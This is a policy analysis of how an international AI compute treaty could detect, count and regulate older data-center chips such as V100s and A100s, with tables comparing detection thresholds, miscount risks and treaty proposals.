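A 10 MW site of old chips would still look unusual even with low-density racks. Its roughly 9,500 A100s, at one server per rack, would need about 3,000 m², and cooling towers become common only in much larger buildings.

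#### The evidence for 10 MW

The threshold comes largely from Joshua Clymer's classifier, a program that uses satellite images to identify data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might start to work anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not report how often it mistook other buildings for data centers, which would matter a lot in a search of a whole country. They acknowledge that their figure is based on a single open analysis, and that intelligence agencies or a more determined search might find smaller sites.

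Open researchers may also miss sites well above 10 MW. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news or databases, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power. A 100 MW site could hold about 95,000 A100s. Epoch AI does better with large sites it already knows about. Its *Google Omaha*, for example, uses satellite images, a model of cooling equipment and regulatory filings to estimate that the site has 237 MW of computing equipment. Researchers can recognise a building as a data center more easily when a news story or permit has already pointed them to it.

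#### Heat and electricity records

Infrared images can show whether a data center is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since the chips run constantly. It cautions that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Satellite images could therefore show that an existing data center is running without revealing that it holds an old AI cluster.

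*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes using electricity consumption to find unauthorised data centers, because consumption is related to the amount of computing. But the relationship depends heavily on the chips. By the figures above, 10 MW could power V100s equivalent to 2,200 H100s, or Blackwell chips equivalent to 9,300. An inspector who assumed modern hardware would overestimate the computing capacity of a site full of old chips.

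Facilities other than AI data centers also draw a constant 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which they consider a probable undercount. They also cite US government data on 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories run continuously too. Inspectors could plausibly visit a few thousand such sites. Above 0.1 MW, the estimate rises to 10,000–30,000 data centers, and millions of other businesses use similar amounts of power. Electricity records are most useful alongside satellite images, since a site that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power. But obtaining the records requires the cooperation of utilities, and they miss sites that generate their own electricity.

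### How much training fits below 10 MW

The table shows what a 10 MW site could hold, assuming the overhead of 1.3, and how much training it could do in the reference run. The last column uses the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues proposed.

| Chip | Number in 10 MW | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of the proposed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 17,600 | 2,200 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 7 |
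| A100 | 9,500 | 3,000 | 8.9 × 10²⁴ | 9 |
| H100 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 18 |
| GB200 | 3,700 | 9,300 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 28 |

Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100-equivalents, a rounded figure. By NVIDIA's maximum ratings, servers holding 10,000 H100s would draw 12.75 MW on their own. With A100s, 10 MW corresponds to less than a third of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The same satellite search would therefore detect a reserve of old chips at a lower total computing speed than a reserve of H100s.

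The V100 result is probably too high. At the 16% to 29% combined efficiency estimated earlier for V100 clusters, the 17,600 chips would perform 3.0 to 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still at least three times the proposed limit.

A lower detection threshold would not solve the problem either. Even if satellites could reliably find every site above 3.2 MW, the size of the largest site the classifier missed, a smaller site could still hold about 3,000 A100s and perform 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 140-server cluster that Tierney and colleagues describe as a standard product has 1,120 A100s. It would need about 1.2 MW and would slightly exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in the reference run.

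### When the extra power would give a site away

The next table turns the calculation around and gives the site power needed to complete a run of a given size in 100 days.

| Run | FLOP | V100 | A100 | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed limit | 10²⁴ | 1.5 MW | 1.1 MW | 0.6 MW | 0.4 MW |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 MW | 4.5 MW | 2.2 MW | 1.4 MW |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 30 MW | 22 MW | 11 MW | 7.2 MW |
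| Current frontier run | 10²⁷ | 1,500 MW | 1,100 MW | 550 MW | 360 MW |

If detection begins at 10 MW, the A100's inefficiency matters only for runs between about 9 × 10²⁴ and 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put a site above the threshold with A100s but below it with H100s. The state could also stay below the threshold by training for longer or across several sites. A reserve of 100,000 A100s would need about 106 MW at one site, but only 5.3 MW at each of 20 sites.

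Using existing buildings probably helps a state more than the older chips' extra power use hurts it, at least for runs of a few times 10²⁴ FLOP. Analysts could notice new construction, but an older server room may already have enough power and cooling to make it unnecessary. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that undeclared chips could also be in declared data centers, among other equipment or in areas that supposedly contain no chips. Satellites could not find those, so inspectors would have to check the rooms themselves. H100s could be hidden in the same places, so this is a reason to worry about old chips mainly because they are easier to obtain without leaving records.

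Very large reserves are harder to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that actively concealed its site might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult. Supplying that much compute with A100s would take 33 to 335 MW, and H100s would need half as much. The top of the A100 range exceeds the estimated power of Colossus in March 2025.

Satellites and electricity records can detect only chips that are running, because a reserve in storage uses no power and gives off no heat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblower programmes and records of each chip's ownership could work even for small clusters. Neither method depends on a site's power use, but ownership records are least complete for the chips that NVIDIA sold first.

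## How accurately an inspectorate could count old chips

NVIDIA's sales records should show how many V100s and A100s it sold. It would be much harder for inspectors to find out where the chips went and which still exist. If they could not account for 5% of the roughly 2.0 million A100s, those 100,000 chips could be used to exceed the proposed training limit many times over.

### Balancing purchases against chips found

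An inspectorate would start with a baseline inventory, a list of the relevant chips in each country when the treaty takes effect. It could test that list with the kind of arithmetic that nuclear inspectors apply to uranium:

chips missing = bought new + imported used − sent abroad − destroyed with proof − found

Suppose chip owners in a country bought 10,000 new A100s, imported another 500 second-hand and sold 1,000 abroad. If they can prove that they destroyed 600 and inspectors find 8,400, then 500 are missing. Those 500 might be in a secret data center, or a recycler might have shredded them in 2023 without keeping a record.

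Each number in the calculation needs its own evidence, and all of that evidence gets weaker with age.

| Evidence | What it can show | Where it fails for old chips |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's sales records | How many chips it sold, when and to whom | The first buyer was often a server maker |
| Warranty and repair records | Who had a particular chip, and whether it failed | Most warranties end after a few years |
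| Serial numbers | Whether a chip has moved or appears twice | They need an earlier list for comparison |
| Distributor and customs records | Sales and border crossings | They may list servers rather than chips, and smugglers falsify them |
| Owners' accounts | Purchases and disposals | A chip can be worth nothing on paper and still work |
| Declarations | What owners say they have | A dishonest owner leaves chips out |
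| Site inspections | Which chips are present | Inspectors have to know about the site |
| Interviews | Moved, sold or forgotten equipment | Staff have left or don't remember |
| Scrap certificates | Which chips no longer exist | Many owners had no reason to get one for each chip |

NVIDIA cannot always identify the final owner of even a new chip. According to Epoch AI, the company estimates its indirect sales from purchase orders, product specifications and internal data. Customers based in Taiwan accounted for about a fifth of NVIDIA's revenue in the year to January 2026, and NVIDIA estimated that 76% of their data-center purchases were for end customers in the United States and Europe. Inspectors would therefore need the server makers' records too. Scher and colleagues propose collecting sales records from chip and server makers for "the previous few years", but counting the first V100s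 would require records going back to 2017.

The final buyer listed in sales records may not have the chips. Epoch AI cites an allegation that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from NVIDIA. Official sales of NVIDIA hardware to China since 2022 total about 400,000 H100-equivalents, and smugglers may have brought in another 300,000 to 1.6 million in 2024 and 2025. A count based only on official sales could miss 43% to 80% of the country's NVIDIA compute. Most of the smuggled chips are newer than the A100, but smugglers can move used A100s by the same routes.

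Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be at different cluster sizes. For domestic authorities looking for groups of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, they rate supply-chain records as only somewhat useful, below mandatory reporting, undercover operations and payments to owners who come forward. But they rate the same records as very useful to foreign inspectors looking for groups of that size, which is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that foreign inspectors might see only samples.

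Paying owners to hand in old chips could work well. A government could buy 100,000 of them for $1 billion at $10,000 each, roughly the price of a new A100 in 2023. It could also pay a lower price for broken chips, so that nobody repairs them in secret. But payments would not help if the government itself were hiding the chips.

### How far open research gets

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. The units are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than chips. The source they cite, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. Its other estimates also add up to the same figure:

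- The five largest US cloud and technology companies own 71% of the total, according to Epoch AI, which is 14.3 million if the total is 20.2 million.
- xAI has about 550,000 H100-equivalents.
- CoreWeave has about 852,000.

These add up to 15.7 million. The 78% figure is very weak evidence of how well old chips can be traced. The data begin in 2022, so they leave out the V100s sold before then and about half of all A100s. The 1.02 million A100s and A800s sold in 2022 and 2023 amount to about 321,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6% of the total. Epoch AI could be wrong about the owner of every one of them and still have traced at least 76% of the world's compute.

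Tracing in this sense relies mostly on estimates of each buyer's share of NVIDIA's revenue, so it also does not follow individual chips. Epoch AI does not estimate which country a chip is in. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it has identified the host facilities for only 15% of the total.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents and leave about a million unaccounted for. That million would equal 3.2 million A100s, which is probably more than NVIDIA ever sold, so it can't be used as an estimate of missing old chips.

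The two public methods of estimating A100 sales differ by about 850,000 chips, so an outside researcher could not detect even a 20% shortfall in the count. An inspectorate with access to NVIDIA's records could remove most of that uncertainty, but it would still have the harder problem of finding out what happened to the chips after the first sale.

### What a miscount is worth in compute

The table converts missing chips into compute, first for all 2.0 million A100s and then for the 319,000 A100s and A800s that Chinese customers probably bought legally. Each multiple is the reference run's compute divided by the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

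| Share missing | Chips missing worldwide | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the limit | Chips missing in China | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 6,300 | 19 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 5% | 100,000 | 32,000 | 94 | 16,000 | 5,000 | 15 |
| 20% | 400,000 | 126,000 | 377 | 64,000 | 20,000 | 60 |

These are upper limits, because they assume that every missing chip works and that one state has gathered them all. Some will be broken, and others will belong to owners who simply failed to report them. The world figures are especially unrealistic, since the missing chips would be spread across dozens of countries.

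The China columns are more relevant to a treaty, and there even a 1% error exceeds the limit. It takes only 1,060 A100s to reach the limit, or 0.3% of China's purchases, and no inventory of used electronics is likely to be that accurate. An error of about 5% seems achievable where a few cooperative companies own most of the chips. For V100s, or in a country with a large resale market, 20% seems more plausible. Both figures are guesses, and scrap is the largest source of uncertainty.

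### Broken, scrapped and stored chips

The central estimate is that 15% of the A100s ever sold will have failed by the end of 2026, which would be about 48,000 of the chips China bought legally. If China claimed to have scrapped that many before joining the treaty, the claim would look normal. If those chips were secretly still working, they could perform 45 times the limit in the reference run.

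Inspectors could not use known failure rates to expose a false claim about lost chips, because those rates are too uncertain to show whether 60% of all A100s still work or nearly all of them do. If a country reported losing 30% of its A100s, it might be lying about half of those losses, or its chips might have failed more often than usual.

Scher and colleagues propose counting broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. Owners could not destroy chips without supervision and would need permission to salvage or resell parts. An owner with 1,000 A100s, 150 of them dead, would have to declare all 1,000 and keep the dead ones until inspectors had overseen their destruction.

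The rule makes it much harder to pass off working chips as scrap once the treaty is in force, but it does not help with chips discarded earlier. Summit's 27,648 V100s left service in 2024. If a laboratory cannot show what became of chips like these, inspectors must either take its word or treat them as missing. Treating them as missing is safer, but it would make honest countries with poor records appear to have secret reserves. Governments could reduce the problem by telling owners now to record the serial numbers of the chips they discard, before the large public A100 machines retire too.

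The draft also covers stored chips. Its definition of a covered chip cluster, the smallest group that a country must declare, includes chips that are merely in the same place, so a pallet of unplugged A100s qualifies if it is large enough. After counting the chips, inspectors could seal the pallet and later check only the seal. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has more than 23,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment.

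### Registers and time limits

The draft sets these deadlines:

- Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country must find all its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register gives the location, type and number of chips, their connections and, where available, their serial numbers.
- At least every 90 days, the country must update the register.
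- At least 14 days before moving any AI chips, it must notify the technical body, which has to approve the transfer.

An appendix to the draft sets a slower timetable for small clusters. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents would take up to two years. Measured by computing speed, a cluster in that last group would contain 51 to 317 A100s, and old chips are hardest to find in clusters of that size. Scher and colleagues do not explain how this timetable fits with the 120-day deadline, and two years would give a state plenty of time to move small groups of chips around.

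It takes fewer old chips to reach the threshold than their speed suggests, because a group also counts as a covered cluster if its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which is 1,280 GB. Seventeen A100s with 80 GB each would exceed that, as would 41 V100s with 32 GB each. Based on speed alone, reaching the threshold would take 51 A100s or 127 V100s.

The count would still miss smaller groups of chips. A university department with two eight-chip A100 servers would have exactly 1,280 GB and would not have to declare them. Scher and colleagues decided against registering every chip because they expect few loose ones to remain once countries have declared their clusters. That is reasonable for H100s, but less so for chips that universities and small companies have been buying and reselling since 2017. Each legal, undeclared server also adds to the chips that inspectors cannot account for, making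 it easier for a state to hide illegal ones among them.

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations, but only four include interviews or other human intelligence. A registry covers only chips that someone has entered, so the four proposals without human intelligence would depend more heavily on honest initial declarations.

### Baselines in earlier treaties

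Most arms-control treaties have covered things that are easier to count than AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite START I, the 1991 treaty that limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers each. It took hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries have declared 97 production facilities. Missile silos and chemical plants are much larger and harder to move than A100s.

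South Africa's enriched uranium is a closer parallel, because inspectors had to reconstruct what a country had made years earlier. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and disclosed only in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors used old operating records from the country's enrichment plant to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced, then compared the result with the declared stock. After about two years, the agency concluded that the two were consistent, given the uncertainties in the data, though it could not rule out a small discrepancy.

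That result depended on conditions that would be hard to repeat with chips. South Africa gave inspectors wide access, and a single state organisation had run the plant and kept its records. NVIDIA's sales figures could replace the plant's production records, but the chips then passed to thousands of owners.

Syria shows what can happen with a less cooperative government. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and by mid-2014 international teams had removed the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. Inspectors then found gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration. Syria amended it repeatedly, and ten years later the inspectors still could not confirm it was complete.

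## Whether a treaty should cover old chips

Whether a treaty needs to cover old chips depends mostly on its ceiling on training compute, and published proposals span the range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. About 1,060 hidden A100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the reference run, so a treaty with that ceiling has to count old chips, even if the count is imperfect. At 10²⁷ FLOP, a state would need more than a million A100s, and inspectors would gain little by tracking them.

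### What existing definitions cover

US export controls apply mainly to individual chips. Since October 2023, their main threshold for data-center accelerators has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The A100, at about 4,990, is just above that threshold, and the V100, at 2,000, is well below it. A per-chip threshold would be a poor basis for a treaty, because a state could collect any number of V100s without exceeding it.

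Rules for whole clusters avoid that problem, but the threshold can be too high to affect old hardware. As Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out, the 2023 US executive order on AI required reports on computing clusters as well as on models. The order, since rescinded, set its cluster threshold at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Reaching it would take about 320,000 A100s, roughly 13 times the number reportedly used to train GPT-4.

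Scher and colleagues set no minimum speed for a single chip. Their limit for undeclared groups of chips is the combined speed or memory (1,280 GB) of 16 H100s. The table applies this limit to a wider range of chips.

| Chip | Smallest covered group, by speed | Smallest covered group, by memory | Speed of the smaller group (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | 127 | 81 | 10.2 |
| V100, 32 GB | 127 | 41 | 5.2 |
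| A100, 40 GB | 51 | 33 | 10.4 |
| A100, 80 GB | 51 | 17 | 5.4 |
| Ascend 910 | 62 | 41 | 10.6 |
| TPU v4 | 58 | 41 | 11.4 |
| MI250X | 42 | 11 | 4.3 |
| H100 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| GB200 | 7 | 7 | 17.7 |

Old chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a group of them reaches the memory limit at a much lower total speed than a group of new chips does. Scher and colleagues included memory in the rule to prevent secret training spread across many small sites. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB holds the training state of an 80-billion-parameter model, which is roughly the largest an undeclared site could train without slow transfers to other storage. Chips in different places also count as one group if they are networked to work together, so a state could not legally connect many exempt sites, though inspectors would still have to discover the connection.

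The limit might have to change. Another version of the draft is on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for such a treaty, and its notes include a possible limit of 8 H100-equivalents. An ordinary server with eight 80 GB A100s would then be exactly at the memory limit, and anyone with two such servers in one room would have to declare them.

### How long an exempt group would take

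Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because that number of chips would take years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP. They assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. The table applies the same utilisation to old chips, which have to train in 16-bit formats.

| Group | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s in FP8 | 7 days | 2.0 years |
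| 50 A100s (exempt by speed, but not by memory) | 15 days | 4.1 years |
| 32 A100s, 40 GB | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 16 A100s, 80 GB | 46 days | 12.7 years |
| 40 V100s, 32 GB | 46 days | 12.7 years |

If the draft limited exempt groups by speed alone, a group of about 50 A100s would be exempt. It would need two weeks to reach the level that requires approval and four years to reach the prohibited level, twice as long as the exempt H100s. The memory rule reduces the group to 16 A100s, which would need 18 years to reach the prohibited level at the reference run's 35% utilisation. A single exempt group of old chips is therefore a smaller problem than an exempt group of H100s, and the draft's limit doesn't need to be adjusted for it.

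The draft also prohibits more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on models that existed before the agreement, many of which anyone can download. Small groups could break this limit sooner. Sixteen H100s could pass it in 73 days. Sixteen 80 GB A100s would need 15 months, although 106 A100s could do it in the 100-day reference run.

### Four proposals, measured in A100s

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. Another, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), proposes a system that could pause large training runs by restricting access to chips. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would channel all frontier development through one international body. The fourth, Anthony Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, combines limits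 on computation with legal liability for dangerous systems.

The numbers in brackets are counts of A100s. For totals in FLOP, the count is how many chips the reference run needs, and for speeds in FLOP/s, it is how many chips have a combined peak speed equal to the limit.

| Proposal | Prohibited total | Total needing approval, a licence or a report | Prohibited speed | Speed needing monitoring, a licence or a report |
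|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (1,060) | 10²² (11) | None | 16 H100s (51) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ (10,600) | None | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ (1.06 million) | 10²⁵ (10,600) | 10¹⁹ (32,000) | 10¹⁷ (320) |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ (1.06 million) | 10²⁵ (10,600) | 10²⁰ (320,000) | 10¹⁸ (3,200) |

These limits do not all work the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ FLOP as a prohibition in the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but that paper gives it only as an example of a threshold for closer scrutiny. Aguirre's speed limits apply to the rate at which a model runs, so a warehouse full of A100s would not break the rule until someone ran one model on more than 320,000 of them. He equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s, which is correct only if the B200s use a much shorter number format than the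 H100s.

Aguirre chose 10²⁷ FLOP because it was larger than any training run at the time. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to it, if the press estimate is right. A ceiling at that level would keep the largest runs at roughly their current size, while a ceiling of 10²⁴ would cut them to about a thousandth of that.

### Arguments for leaving old chips out

Old chips will make up about 1.4% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026, and less each year after that if production continues. But Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. This is clearly right for a ceiling far below the frontier, though it is less convincing for a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a chip generation with 1.4% of the world's compute could hardly support a run that large in secret.

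Old chips' high power use is a good reason to leave them out of a treaty only if the treaty's compute ceiling is high. Power use would probably expose a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on A100s but not one of 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 11 MW, which a state could split between two sites to avoid detection.

Counting would also be expensive. Smaller owners outside China have an estimated 570,000 A100s. If they kept an average of 100 at each site, inspectors would have 5,700 places to check, about eight times the 700 or so nuclear facilities the IAEA monitors. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that chip regulation would be a nuisance for the AI chip industry but would hardly affect anyone else. Its argument relies on regulating a few large factories, which does not help with chips that left them years ago.

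Some of this burden would fall on universities. Scher and colleagues propose physically moving clusters smaller than 1,000 H100-equivalents into larger monitored facilities. Linköping's Berzelius, with 752 A100s, is well below that size. Owners would still own their chips but use them remotely, which *If Anyone Builds It* considers acceptable because cloud customers already work that way. It might not be acceptable to a university that processes confidential medical data on its own premises. Under the memory rule, even a department with three eight-chip servers of 80 GB A100s would have to declare them, although their combined speed is less than half that of the H100s the draft allows.

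The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is a precedent for leaving out what inspectors cannot verify. It did not ban underground nuclear tests, because they were hard to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for decades, and did not agree to cap the size of those tests until 1974. A partial treaty can still be worth having, but states may use whatever it leaves out.

### Arguments for including them

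The case for covering old chips is strongest when the treaty's compute ceiling is low, because fewer chips are needed to exceed it. If a treaty ignored the A100s and A800s that Chinese customers bought legally, those chips could together perform up to 300 times the proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the reference run. If the treaty covered them but the count missed 5%, the missed chips could still perform up to 15 times the limit. Inclusion would still help, because a smaller violation is less dangerous and a state would take a greater risk by hiding chips it was obliged to declare, though someone who thinks only a reliable ban is worth the trouble could reject inclusion on these numbers.

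Exempting old chips would weaken inspections in another way. Inspectors who found 2,000 A100s in an unmarked building would have no violation to report unless they could prove what the chips had been used for.

For a few years, algorithmic progress strengthens the case for covering old chips. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents has to fall at the same rate to have the same effect. Measured by chip speed, the limit would drop from 51 A100s to 17 after one year, 6 after two and 2 after three. But Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those. They propose restricting research to prevent this. If the restrictions failed for long enough, old data-center chips would be only a small part of the problem.

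Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar advance would let about 150 A100s do the work of 1,060. It might come with little warning, and a treaty body that had never counted old chips would have to start counting them only then.

Old chips can also generate rollouts, which frees newer chips for training. Whether that work counts towards a limit depends on how the treaty defines training compute. Keep the Future Human would include the computation used to prepare a model's training data, and would trace it back through any other AI models that produced the data. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run but do not say whether generating rollouts counts. The definition matters because, as Fenwick notes, a large "teacher"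 model can help to train a smaller one that is nearly as capable but stays below a limit. Under the broader definition, inspectors would need to know what old chips produced even if nobody used those chips for training. The argument about rollouts applies mainly to states that also have newer chips outside the treaty's control.

### Monitoring chips without built-in security

Finding old chips is not enough, because a state could also misuse chips it had declared. Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about preventing this, arguing that inspectors can check each chip separately, so monitoring does not become fundamentally harder as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. However, their result excludes legacy and general-purpose chips that lack built-in security. They suggest that equipment outside the chip might provide that security instead, but whether it can in every case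 is an open question.

Some of that equipment would work with any generation of chip. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that devices to record traffic entering and leaving a data center would cost less than 0.01% of the site's value. Recording traffic between the chips inside would be harder and would probably have to be introduced in stages. Scher and colleagues also propose slow network cables, which have enough capacity for running models but not for ordinary large-scale training. Low-communication training methods weaken that safeguard, and an operator could replace the cables if nobody was monitoring the site.

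*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that engineers could add monitoring features to existing chips within one or two years if authorities were already tracking them. That may be too optimistic for the V100, because NVIDIA plans to stop maintaining its driver in 2028. The draft's fallback for any chip that inspectors cannot monitor is to switch it off and keep checking that it stays off. Owners lose less by switching off old chips than new ones, because old chips do less useful work for the electricity they use.

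### Five ways to treat old chips

| Option | What owners would do | Effect on a hidden reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Full inclusion | Register every chip and accept monitoring | No legal undeclared chips to hide among |
| Inclusion above a cluster size | Declare larger groups and accept monitoring | Similar, but small groups stay unrecorded |
| One-off declaration | Report all chips once | A baseline, but no check on later use |
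| Purchase and destruction | Hand over chips for payment | Fewer chips that could be diverted later |
| Exclusion with review | Nothing at first | None until the rules change |

**Full inclusion** would require a register of roughly two million working V100s and A100s. The register would show inspectors most clearly which chips honest owners have, but a government hiding chips would leave them off. Full inclusion would therefore be only modestly better than a cluster rule, and it would involve many more owners.

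**Covering old chips only in clusters above a set size** concentrates effort on groups that could do significant training. How hard this is to enforce depends on the threshold. *If Anyone Builds It* says that data centers with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, that it is unclear whether those with 1,000 are, and that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

A one-off declaration would be much cheaper, because inspectors could check samples against NVIDIA's sales records without visiting every site again. If a tenth of the chips changed hands or left service each year, about 41% of the entries would be wrong after five years, but the list would still be a better starting point than sales records from 2020.

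**Purchase and destruction** of the 570,000 A100s that smaller owners hold outside China would cost about $5.7 billion, at $10,000 each. Instead of cash, a government could offer the owners equal computing speed on H100s in a monitored data center, which would cost about the same at 2025 prices. Inspectors never have to check a destroyed chip again, and a state that withdraws from the treaty is left with less hardware. However, owners with long rental contracts might demand more money.

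**Exclusion with review** would avoid the initial effort of covering old chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts meet regularly to revise compute limits, using tests of what models can do with less computation than before. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body immediately change the size of covered clusters in an emergency, for up to 30 days without further approval. But inspectors could not count two million newly covered chips in that time.

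### Which option fits which ceiling

The share of chips that inspectors can safely miss rises in proportion to the ceiling. The table uses the 319,000 A100s and A800s that Chinese customers probably bought legally, and assumes that every missing chip works.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | A100s needed in 100 days | Share of China's purchases | Share if the run lasts a year | Option the numbers favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
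| 10²⁴ | 1,060 | 0.3% | 0.1% | Inclusion above 16 H100-equivalents, plus purchase and destruction |
| 10²⁵ | 10,600 | 3% | 0.9% | Inclusion above about 100 H100-equivalents |
| 10²⁶ | 106,000 | 33% | 9% | One-off declaration |
| 10²⁷ | 1.06 million | 330% | 91% | Exclusion with review |

At 10²⁴ FLOP, no realistic count is accurate enough, so the treaty needs every measure that reduces the number of unaccounted-for chips. Payments would encourage private owners to come forward, and destroying their chips would keep them from disappearing later. Inspectors would also have to rely on whistleblowers and intelligence to find chips the count had missed.

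At 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors could tolerate missing 3%, which is close to the 5% error that seems achievable with cooperative owners. A higher cluster line would let inspectors skip the smallest groups, which take the most work to find. If the line were 100 H100-equivalents in both speed and memory, a state would need 106 exempt groups of 100 A100s to reach the ceiling in the reference run. Coordinating that many sites in secret would be hard. Most university departments would also be exempt.

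None of the four proposals has a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, but negotiators could easily settle on one between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. Inspectors comparing a declaration with sales records should notice if a third of a country's A100s are missing. The case for a one-off declaration is weaker if a state is willing to train for a year, because it would then need to hide only 9%, which inspectors might not notice. The case also assumes that inspectors monitor large data centers anyway because of the newer chips in them. Otherwise, a state could declare its old chips honestly and then use them for a prohibited run.

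To reach a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, China would have to run nearly all its A100s and A800s for a year, including those in commercial use. Old chips could still help a state with a large hidden stock of newer ones, but inspectors would do better to look for the newer chips. But the two proposals with this ceiling also regulate runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more. If their supporters also want to verify that lower limit, they need the chip coverage it requires.

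Excluding old chips is also hard to reverse. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in just over six years. At a constant failure rate of one per nine chip-years, half of today's working chips would still be usable by then. Even a treaty with a high ceiling would therefore benefit from a one-off declaration of old chips at the start, while many owners still have their purchase records.
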